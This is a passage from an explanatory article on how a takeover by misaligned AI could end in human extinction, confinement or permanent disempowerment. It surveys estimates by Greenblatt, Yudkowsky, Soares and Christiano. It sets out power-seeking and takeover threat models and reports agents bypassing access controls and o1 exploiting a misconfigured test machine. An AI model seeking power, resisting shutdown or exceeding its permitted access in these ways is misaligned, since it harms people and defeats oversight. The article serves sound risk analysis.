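# How misaligned advanced AI could harm humanity: extinction, confinement, lock-in and dependence

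## What counts as a catastrophe when people survive

Misaligned artificial intelligence is AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and would reject. Researchers have written extensively about what could happen if such systems became far more capable than people and came into conflict with them. Human extinction gets the most attention. In other outcomes, people survive, perhaps in great numbers and in some comfort, but permanently lose their freedom of movement, their say over the future, or the ability to manage without machines they do not control. Researchers classify these outcomes using several sets of terms that do not quite match.

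### Misalignment and takeover

Misalignment is already an everyday engineering problem on a small scale. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). In one case, an internal model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

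The argument that misaligned behaviour could lead to catastrophe depends on AIs gaining power. An AI could achieve a great many goals more easily with more money, more computing hardware and no one able to switch it off, so a capable system might seek those things without valuing them for their own sake. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) summarises the power-seeking model as one in which future AIs acquire power in this way and then use it to cause either human extinction or the disempowerment of humanity. The step between seeking power and these outcomes is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power over what happens in the world.

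*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a conceptual analysis, stresses that the argument does not depend on hatred and that its claim is conditional. Whether a system seeks resources depends on its objective and the constraints around it, so a capable AI will not necessarily do so.

An AI takeover determines who holds power, but not what happens to everyone else. The AIs might kill people, either deliberately or as a side effect of some project. They might also confine people, keeping them alive under limits on where they live, what they do or how many of them there are, which an AI sets and they cannot change. Takeover and extinction therefore need separate names, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other.

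### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that no human being remains alive. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this definition strictly. They would not count a disaster that killed billions but left survivors, or one that left a last generation unable to have children, for as long as that generation lived. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain how an AI would kill everyone. People live all over the planet, and some of them depend very little on modern infrastructure, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to reach the survivors.

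An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction. The idea comes largely from two philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) explains this loss of potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures and distinguishes three kinds: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Lock-in usually has a narrower meaning, which is that a set of values, beliefs or institutions becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it.

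Mass death alone does not make a catastrophe existential. Global catastrophic risks, the broader class, "lack a single crisp definition", according to the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book, Ord mentioned one possible definition, a single disaster that kills at least 10% of everyone alive. The Black Death may have reached that threshold. It killed about a third of the people in Europe, but civilisation there did not collapse. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a collapse must be global and irreversible to count as existential.

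On Ord's view, *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without an existential catastrophe. He uses "humanity" to mean something like humanity or its rightful heirs, and he allows that the heirs might be artificial minds if they could fulfil the potential people have now. Misaligned AIs are poor candidates, since by definition they pursue goals that people would reject, but whether extinction counts as existential still depends on an assumption about what comes after. Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly assume that, in the scenarios they assess, nothing of value to humanity's future outlives the species.

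Bostrom's classification, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), turns on technological maturity, roughly the stage at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever attain. It has four classes:

- Human extinction, in which humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never get there, because they fail to rebuild after a collapse, level off, or collapse again and again.
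- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a form that is bad and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later throws them away.

A world where people survive under misaligned AI would most naturally count as a flawed realisation, and its technology could be very advanced. Stagnation fits better if the AIs keep people at a low level of development, or if a failed takeover leaves civilisation in ruins and nobody manages to rebuild it.

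### Dystopias that some, none or most people want

Ord classifies unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the dystopia and impose it on the rest. The EA Forum's entry on the subject gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a fictional example and North Korea as an arguable local one.

An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but that persists because each person's best move, given what the others do, keeps it going. In a toy example from the writer Scott Alexander, a society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but the first to stop would be killed by the rest.

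In a desired dystopia, most inhabitants approve of their society and do not notice or do not mind what has been lost. Bostrom's example is a society that hands over more and more of its activity to digital minds that turn out to have no conscious experience. The resulting civilisation might look thriving and technologically advanced but contain nobody for whom anything could go well or badly.

Confinement by an AI does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is an enforced dystopia if the AI counts among the actors who want it. If only people count, it is an undesired dystopia, even though it does not involve the failure of coordination that the electric-shock case illustrates. Subjects of a human tyranny can hope that their rulers will quarrel, age or change their minds, but people confined by an AI may have no such hope.

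What counts as a dystopia also depends on moral theory, so two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree on whether it was an existential catastrophe. The EA Forum's entry gives the example of a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible. For them, a world where everyone permanently lived as well as the most privileged citizens of rich countries do today might be a dystopia, because far more happiness was possible.

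The definition of existential catastrophe is also unsettled. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival versions, some based on loss of potential and others on loss of expected value. Suppose that misaligned AIs take over and leave people a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever regaining control. If potential means the best future still possible, it remains after the takeover. But nearly all of the expected value, which weights each future by its probability, is lost. Definitions can also differ on whether to judge an event by the prospects it leaves at the time or by how history turns out. If people did regain control against those odds, the takeover could count as a catastrophe by the first standard but not by the second.

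### Three endpoints and the chance of recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki do without the notion of dystopia and ask what people have permanently lost. They name three endpoints:

- Human extinction, in the strict biological sense.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse. People may survive, but the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation has gone for good. A collapse that lasts for centuries is still recoverable if a way back stays open, and the recovered world need not resemble the present one.
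- Permanent human disempowerment. Humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with every realistic means of regaining it, possibly while remaining healthy and rich.

The endpoints can overlap and need not occur in a particular order. "Disempowerment" without the word "permanent" means the same loss of influence, but leaves open whether people can recover it. People still have influence if they have a practical ability, through their institutions, to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. They need not supervise every action or understand every component of the systems around them, so ordinary delegation easily meets this standard. A world in which AI enables a few dozen people to rule all the others is harder to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the distribution of influence among people unresolved, so it is unclear under their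 definition whether humanity has lost its agency in that world or only most humans have.

For paths that pass through a sudden catastrophe they offer a simple piece of accounting. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about, and let *Q* be the probability, once *C* has happened, that humanity avoids all three endpoints. Then:

existential risk by way of catastrophe = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*)

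Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how the formula works. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of recovery, *Q*, is 90%, the existential risk is 0.10 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.01, or 1%. Recoverability generally means the chance that people can restore what they lost in a catastrophe. *Q* is slightly broader because it also covers whether humanity survives, since nobody could rebuild after extinction.

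*Q* depends on avoiding every endpoint, and it can't be found simply by multiplying the separate chances. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 99% chance of escaping extinction, 95% of escaping irreversible collapse and 92% of escaping permanent disempowerment. The chance of escaping all three could be anywhere from 86%, if no two failures occur together, to 92%, if extinction and collapse occur only in scenarios that also count as permanent disempowerment. Multiplication gives about 86.5%, which is right only if the three are independent, and a shock that brings down institutions is likely to affect all of them.

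*Q* can also fall when humanity becomes safer. For example, a safety measure might mostly prevent milder catastrophes, cutting the chance of any catastrophe from 10% to 4% but the chance of an unrecoverable one only from 1% to 0.8%. The chance of recovery, given a catastrophe, would then fall from 90% to 80%, even though catastrophes of both kinds had become less likely.

Gradual disempowerment is people's loss of influence as AI replaces them step by step in work, government and culture, without a sudden takeover. It does not fit the formula, because it may contain no event *C*. Bales, writing about systemic harms from AI more generally, describes damage that comes from many actors and diffuse changes rather than from a single agent or acute event. Without such an event, there is no aftermath in which rebuilding could start. Gradual disempowerment also erodes the means of recovery. A government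 that hands its analysis to AI systems loses influence over its decisions, and after some years it also loses the staff who could have taken the work back. Losing those staff produces dependence, a state in which people cannot stop using a system without severe loss because the skills or institutions it replaced are gone.

Sienicki and Sienicki handle this by adding a second term:

total existential risk = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without *C*)

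If the slow route carried a 3% risk in the example above, the total would be 4%, and three quarters of that would come from the second term. Leaving out the second term amounts to assuming it is zero. The distinction also matters for policy, because stockpiles and emergency plans raise *Q* but may do nothing about the slow route. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, protection against the slow route comes from retained expertise, independent infrastructure and decisions that people can still contest, all in place well before any crisis.

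An outcome can be existential even if it unfolds slowly. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* applies the term to "slower moving" cases as well as sudden disasters, and gives Ord's discussion of climate change as an example. The main worry there is what present actions might make unavoidable later, and that worry could come true even if climate change killed nobody this century.

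### What a narrower definition leaves out

A study's definition of catastrophe determines which harms it covers. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger sorted several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose actions are to blame, from a programmer's error to a war between AIs. They complained that public debate focused on either mild harms such as unemployment or extinction by a single-minded superintelligence, and their classification includes many of the scenarios in between. But they counted an outcome as catastrophic only if it ended in human extinction or the end of civilisation. They explicitly excluded wider damage to humanity's potential, the distortion of human values, technological unemployment, and suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any so far.

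The grid lists some of the excluded processes as causes, including robots that replace humans and an economy that grows without them. Under the paper's definition, these matter because of what they might lead to. If they stopped halfway and left people alive and fed but without any influence, the result would not count as a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki would call that world permanently disempowered if no way back remained. For Ord, whether it was a catastrophe would depend on how much of value was left in it.

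### Five questions for every case

Classifications differ on what counts as a catastrophe when people survive, so it is safer to describe each outcome by its features before naming it. Five questions cover most of the distinctions these classifications are meant to draw.

1. Who dies? The answer may be everyone, a large part of the population or nobody, and estimates for a takeover differ widely.
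2. How do the survivors live? Comfort, confinement and extreme suffering are all compatible with survival, and whether the worst of them is worse than extinction is a moral question that the definitions leave open.
3. Who decides? Power may lie with AIs, with a few people who command them, or with institutions that keep their formal authority and have lost the ability to use it.
4. How fast does it happen? A takeover within days gives people something to notice and perhaps to resist. A transfer of authority over decades may never offer an obvious moment to object.
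5. Can people undo it? Severity does not answer this, and neither does the passage of time. A society that has failed to recover after fifty years may still recover in the next fifty, so a claim of permanence needs its own account of why no way back remains.

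## Extinction and mass death after an AI takeover

Some researchers put the expected deaths from a takeover by misaligned AIs at about half of the people now alive, while others expect it to kill everyone. The most detailed estimate is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He puts the chance that a takeover causes extinction at around 25% and expected deaths at around 50% of people now alive. Expected deaths are the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, so an even chance of everyone or nobody dying would also give 50%.

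Both figures assume that a takeover has happened. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, for instance, they would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction by this route. Greenblatt does not count cases where AIs gain their power through deals with people and largely honour those deals. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he sets out his steps, so a reader who disagrees with the total can see which step to change.

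### Three causes of death

An AI might kill people because doing so helps it take over. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most of humanity or almost nobody, depending on how powerful the AI is. A weaker AI would find it harder to be sure of success without killing people, and might still see the survivors as a threat afterwards. Failed takeover attempts by earlier AIs could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one would gain from something like a pandemic. But an AI might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

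Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that human extinction would be harder to bring about than many people assume. An AI whose only goal was to take over could stop killing once the survivors could no longer prevent the takeover.

Greenblatt's second cause, industrial expansion, could supply the extra step that Sienicki and Sienicki require of any argument for extinction. Once in control, AIs might build factories, power plants and computers very quickly. They could boil the oceans with waste heat, take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, or eventually dismantle the planet. They could do this without wishing to harm anyone, and it would kill even people who had survived a war or a plague. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies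 the risks of very capable AI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

AIs might not want to expand so fast. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that commercial training makes easygoing AIs less likely, because solving hard problems takes persistence. His example is a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The software the model was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a misconfigured interface on the test machine and used it to launch a new copy of the software that printed the answer. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but only weak evidence about what an AI would do with a planet. Greenblatt gives little weight to the possibility of unambitious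 AIs because, if several AIs held power and only some wanted rapid expansion, it would still happen unless the others coordinated to prevent it or fought them.

The third cause is that an AI might actively want to kill people or change them in ways that amount to killing them. People feature heavily in the data and feedback that shape an AI, so it might end up with preferences specifically about people. Greenblatt's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against another party that cares about them. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the humans alive at the time.

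### The price of sparing people

Greenblatt accepts that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would eventually kill everyone. He puts the chance of extinction after a takeover below 100% because keeping people alive would take so few of the AIs' resources that a very weak reason might be enough.

For the AIs, the main drawback of protecting people is that it would delay their expansion. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Any delay matters to an AI that wants to spread through space, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. But the reachable universe is so large that he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control.

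This estimate is for keeping people alive, not for preserving a living planet. An AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Preserving the Earth would take a larger share of the AI's resources, though he guesses still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, might take only about a trillionth. Survival is a separate question from what life would be like for people kept in these ways.

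Even if an AI would lose very little by sparing humanity, that does not help if it has no wish to do so. Yudkowsky illustrates this in the MIRI essay. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap to light the Earth. The same fraction of the 170 billion dollars then owned by the businessman Bernard Arnault is about 77 dollars, yet Arnault does not give 77 dollars to everyone who would like it. If he did spend that much on something, it would be mainly because he wanted it, and very little because he was rich.

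Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that AIs would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is big. His argument refutes that view, but Greenblatt does not hold it. Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could survive by trading with AIs. Under the law of comparative advantage, a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at producing everything, but the law does not guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land and energy needed to keep it alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth the cost of their feed.

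So the AI needs a motive to spare people, and Greenblatt suggests two. The AI may care slightly about people as a by-product of training, or someone else may make it worthwhile to spare them. This could be an alien civilisation that the AI meets later and that is willing to trade for living humans. It could also be a party that the AI never meets, through acausal trade, in which two agents with no contact each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, humans who kept control in another branch of the universe might run simulations in which an AI believes it has beaten humanity, and reward the AIs that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to be kind. Greenblatt thinks that even a tiny fraction of powerful beings with an interest in human survival might be enough, but he notes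 that the AI would have to take such considerations seriously, which is not obvious.

Greenblatt's argument also needs an AI whose concern for people grows with its wealth, so that it will spend a small *share* of whatever it has, however much that is. In a comment under Greenblatt's notes, a reader imagines an AI that counts each killing as a loss of one unit of value and the use of a star as a gain of 1,000 units. This AI would value eight billion lives as much as eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to save them. But a large galaxy holds about a hundred billion stars, and if a month's delay put even one such galaxy out of reach, the AI would not wait.

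### Why an AI might not pay

Even an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might not do so. Greenblatt gives several reasons, and the simplest is impatience. An agent's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a gain next period compared with the same gain now. If an AI's monthly discount factor is *δ* and sparing people delays all its plans by a month, it loses a share 1 − *δ* of the total value. With *δ* = 0.9999999999, the loss is one part in ten billion, which is almost nothing. An AI that discounted the future at 3% a year, as an investor might, would have a monthly factor of about 0.9975. It would lose about 0.25% from the same delay, roughly 25 million times as much.

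The claim that an AI would give up little by saving people therefore applies only to extremely patient AIs. Greenblatt's partial answer is that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they have less to gain from rewards that come late and more reason to accept a deal that people offer them now.

Competition could also make an AI less willing to delay its expansion to protect people. If several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down, one that stops to protect people may lose a large part of its share to the others. A few days' head start adds almost nothing to the total resources available to the AIs, but it might decide which of them gets those resources. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who discussed the question in a 2023 reply to Soares, considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

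Finally, an AI might never get round to keeping humans alive. Human organisations are bad at pursuing small goals unrelated to their main work, even ones that need few resources, because even a trivial task takes somebody's attention. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion may be better able to attend to such goals, and he rates this kind of neglect as plausible but unlikely.

### Adding up the estimate

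Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive is not enough, for the reasons above. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%.

He then adjusts for a perhaps 30% chance that the AI has a large motive, meaning that it would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. Such a motive would probably overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the product to 0.72. The chance that AIs do not want a fast expansion raises it a little further. His final estimate is about a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

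He does not derive the 15% chance of extinction, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone. That would make sense, since on his account everyone dies in that case. Expected deaths from expansion are about 30% of people: 15 percentage points from extinction, about 7 from cases in which most people die but some survive, and about 7 from cases in which fewer die.

The other two causes then go on top.

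| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

For extinction, the sum is roughly:

15% + 4% + (0.85 × 5%) ≈ 23%

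Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes combined, which gives:

expected deaths = 25% + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

He reports this as around 50%. He does not show how he reached the 35%, but it fits his other figures. Treating the causes as independent and removing the extinction cases from each gives about 36%.

All the probabilities in these calculations are guesses. So are the length of the delay and the resources lost to it, though those estimates rest on some reasoning about physics and industry. Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In the 2023 discussion of Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it did, or about a 33% chance of extinction given a takeover. He later edited the comment to give perhaps a 20% chance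 of more than 99% dying. He made the change after thinking about the question for longer, without any new experiment or observation.

The total is most sensitive to the first number, the chance that AIs would care about people even slightly. Two people can agree about how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity, about the physics and about most of the model, and still end up at opposite ends of the range because they disagree about this chance. The reader who proposed the AI that trades lives against stars put it at 10% to 15% at most, with about 1% from preferences left over from training, 1% from deals with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5% to 10% from aliens. If the chance of a motive is 10% instead of 85%, and indifferent AIs would kill everyone, as Greenblatt assumes, extinction from expansion alone becomes close to 90% likely.

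### The case that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the high end in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim, quoted in Lawfare's review, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at essentially every mental task.

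Soares had set out much of the reasoning in a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?* He considers an AI that is wholly indifferent to people and gives several reasons, each of which he thinks leads to human death. The AI could use the energy in plants and animals to speed up its first steps. If it enclosed the Sun or took it apart, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a real rival, and Soares thinks dismantling humanity would be easier than monitoring it for ever.

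Soares also argues that the survival of cows is little reason to expect an AI to spare people. People keep cows because they cannot yet turn the same matter into something more useful to them. When cars replaced horses, the horse population fell sharply, and the horses that remain are mostly there because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would spare them, but Soares thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

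The book's online supplement gives the reason in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Suppose an AI picks up millions of preferences in training, and one of them is that free people should get what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its other preferences to distort that one. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. The AI could also interpret the preference in many ways. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might decide that all living things count nearly equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms. They use these examples to illustrate their view that there are many ways to care slightly about people, and that few of them end well.

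They do not claim complete certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, compares their title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might save the friend, but nobody would add that qualification while shouting. They still call everyone's death overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

### Christiano's reply

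In a comment replying to Soares's post, Christiano said he thought billions of deaths were reasonably likely after a takeover, with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. His main complaint was that Soares had not quantified what an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion this way. He argued that with gains that small, even a faint preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI killed people, so the debate should focus on those preferences.

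He thought the energy in plants and animals was negligible compared with the delay, and that a fairly advanced AI civilisation could protect itself from human interference for much less than a trillionth of its wealth. But he took seriously the danger that a weak AI might kill most people during the takeover, because that could be the easiest way to win.

Christiano used humans as evidence that AIs might have such preferences. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and human societies spend far more than that on preserving nature, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. In the discussion under another of Soares's 2023 posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano added that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, even powerless ones. Humans are the only advanced minds anyone has seen, and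 one example is weak evidence, but Christiano thought it was enough to make it unreasonable to be nearly certain that AIs would lack this trait.

Soares replied that the phrase "what weaker creatures want" hides most of the difficulty, since someone who simply gave teenagers the power to carry out their present philosophies might ruin them. Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes asking the creatures you are trying to help, and trying something else if they would find your help as bad as murder. Another participant doubted the human example itself. This person loathed factory farming and wished chickens well but would not mind a future without chickens, an attitude that would not keep a species alive.

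Many language models already appear to care about people, but Soares did not think this was strong evidence that they do. He argued in the first discussion that predicting how a caring person would sound is different from caring, and that if a model did care about something, it would probably be something that resembles human welfare only under ordinary conditions. Another commenter replied that later stages of training do more than teach prediction, and that a model that understands human values well is easier to direct towards them. Neither could point to a test that would distinguish the two accounts. A model's behaviour while people can still correct it or switch it off also does not establish how it would act once they no longer could.

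Soares and Christiano disagreed less about the facts than their headline claims suggest. Soares added a note to clarify that his post was only about a fully indifferent AI. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about *something* like humans, but he expected it to build an optimised imitation of people, which he counted as killing them. He also thought it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, and he did not confidently rule out some small future for humanity. Unlike Christiano, he did not expect long fights between AIs over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

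They also differed little about how worried people should be. Christiano wrote that a 50% chance of everyone dying was "practically as alarming" as a 95% chance, and objected to the higher figure because he thought it was wrong. Greenblatt agrees that the difference between such figures should not much change what anyone does. Another participant saw another reason for accuracy: most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so overstating the risk of death could frighten them into supporting a cause they would otherwise weigh differently.

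An AI's faint preferences about people might also be unkind. One commenter asked why an AI that devotes a trillionth of its concern to protecting the weak might not devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. His argument challenges the assumption that an AI would be completely indifferent to people, but it does not show that those it kept alive would be glad to be alive.

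### Almost everyone or almost no one

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, one commenter estimated the expected share of people who would die after an AI takeover at about 89%. The commenter thought that either few people or nearly everyone would probably be killed.

The commenter argued that people faced with boiling oceans would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. The commenter also argued that defences tend to hold up well and then fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals or an army collapses and leaves civilians unprotected, and compared this to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills around half of the passengers. The commenter doubted that a rogue AI would calmly weigh a month's delay against distant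 galaxies. Present-day systems that defy people often seem confused or malicious, and such a system might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself.

The point about resistance is strongest before a takeover is complete. In Greenblatt's main scenario, the AIs already have effectively all power when the expansion begins, so they have little reason to exterminate people who pose no threat. The point about irrationality weakens his estimate more, because the estimate depends on AIs noticing that they can satisfy a weak preference using few resources, and then doing so.

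The 89% also depends on which outcomes count as a takeover. The commenter gave a 29% chance to extinction or a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance to a death toll between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance to a toll below 1%. If only the first two groups count as takeovers, and the second loses half its people on average, the expected death toll from a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. This calculation excludes any takeover that kills less than 1% of people. Greenblatt allows for takeovers that kill almost nobody, which lowers his average. Some of the gap between 50% and 89% may therefore come from differences in what each counts as a takeover.

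### What counts as death and extinction

Greenblatt's totals depend on unusual definitions of death and extinction. He counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, turns them into extremely different people or changes them in a way they would consider about as bad as death. Uploading counts as death unless the person consents to it or would be content with it on reflection.

Greenblatt defines extinction as a takeover causing every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction biologically, which would classify some futures differently. If an AI rewrote every human mind but left the bodies healthy, Greenblatt could call that extinction, even though *Homo sapiens* would still exist. Greenblatt would not count it as extinction if everyone happily became software and no bodies remained, although the species would be gone.

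Because Greenblatt's 2025 definition of extinction uses a 300-year window, it includes outcomes in which nobody dies early. If AIs let everyone live out a normal life but prevented any more births, no one would be left within about a century. In his 2023 estimate, Greenblatt said he was not counting such cases as killing. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that a probability of avoiding extinction is not very informative unless it comes with a period of time.

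Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use a looser term in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, calling an event omnicidal if it kills all or almost all humans. An AI that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million alive. That would be an omnicide and would add almost as much to Greenblatt's expected deaths as extinction would, but it would not count toward his 25% estimate for extinction.

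## Survival in confinement, servitude or suffering

An AI that seized power and spared people would decide how they lived, and its decision would depend largely on why it spared them. If it cared about people slightly, or expected another party to reward it for keeping them, it would only need them alive and out of its way, which suggests it would confine them. If it wanted something that people produce, it would have a reason to put them to work. The futures with the most suffering mainly involve minds that do not exist yet, which an AI might build for its own purposes.

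### Forms of confinement

In the most generous form of confinement, people keep a living Earth, with its oceans, farmland and cities, and the AI takes the rest of the solar system. It might forbid spacecraft and large computers, cap the population, and above all stop anyone from building a rival AI. Many people would never run into these limits. *Risks of astronomical suffering*, a short online guide, describes a world in which an AI keeps humans as "pets", limiting their growth without causing immense suffering, and does not class it as a suffering risk. People could still find such a life empty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes futures in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because machines do every meaningful activity better. It calls these "ikigai risks", after a Japanese word for a purpose in life.

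An AI that used the planet for industry could move people into a sealed shelter. Feeding them would take little energy by its standards. Yudkowsky calculates in his essay for MIRI that eight billion human bodies, running on about 100 watts each, need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food under lamps wastes most of the energy, but even a thousand times those 800 gigawatts would be under 1% of that sunlight. The people inside would depend on the AI for air, water and heat.

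The AI could also keep a small population, as a zoo does, and let everyone else die. Or it could keep people only as uploads, which it could pause, copy or edit without their knowing.

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimates that preserving Earth would take the most of the AI's resources, a shelter less and uploads the least. He does not rank the zoo. Sparing people would mostly delay the AI, and it could house ten thousand people sooner than eight billion, so a zoo would probably take less of its resources than a shelter for everyone.

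The options that use the fewest of the AI's resources also leave people the least chance of recovery. On a preserved Earth, people would still have land, tools and each other. People in a shelter could not survive outside it, and uploads would not control the computer they ran on. An AI with only a weak preference for keeping humans in existence would therefore tend to choose an arrangement they could not escape, unless it also cared about their freedom or about nature. It might not keep real people at all. One reader of Greenblatt's notes guessed that human-related goals left over from training would nearly always lead an AI to simulate crude imitations of humans that constantly praised its work.

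The commenter who put expected deaths from a takeover at about 89% doubts that it would leave a large population living in shelters. For billions to die while many others lived, the AI would have to care about people enough to take power without exterminating them, which is probably harder, but not enough to avoid killing billions as a side effect. The commenter thinks few motives would meet both conditions.

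This objection is strong if the AI values each human life separately. If one life is worth the trouble of saving, the next probably is too, so the AI would save almost everybody or almost nobody. But the objection doesn't account for strong motives that a small number of people would satisfy. A few thousand seeds are enough for a seed bank to preserve a plant. Similarly, an AI that wanted the human species to continue, or wanted living specimens to trade with aliens, might guard a few thousand people carefully and have no interest in the rest. This makes a human zoo easier to explain than a large population surviving while billions die.

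### An AI that taxes people

People might fare better if the AI had a use for them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson examines an AI that gives human welfare no weight but wants things that people make. In his example, the AI wants to produce as many paperclips as possible, so it needs zinc, which people own.

Thompson first considers a case where governments are strong enough to punish theft, so the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. If governments are too weak to punish theft, people may still be able to move some of their production to a rival AI's territory. Each AI then has a reason to take less, since people will leave if it takes too much. If one AI dominates, or the rivals collude, people are trapped.

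Thompson argues that even trapped people might avoid the worst. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of autocracy, in which a secure ruler has a stake in what his subjects produce next year and so does not rob them of everything today. The argument needs four quantities:

- *S* is the AI's gain from taking everything once.
- *s* is its gain per period afterwards, when people have less reason or ability to produce.
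- *T* is its gain per period from taxing, which means taking a share and leaving people enough to carry on.
- *d* is its discount factor, which is closer to 1 the more patient it is.

Thompson assumes that *S* is greater than *T* and that *T* is greater than *s*. The value of taxing for ever is

*T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *d*)

The value of taking everything now, and whatever is left in each later period, is

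*S* + *ds* + *d*²*s* + … = *S* + *ds* / (1 − *d*)

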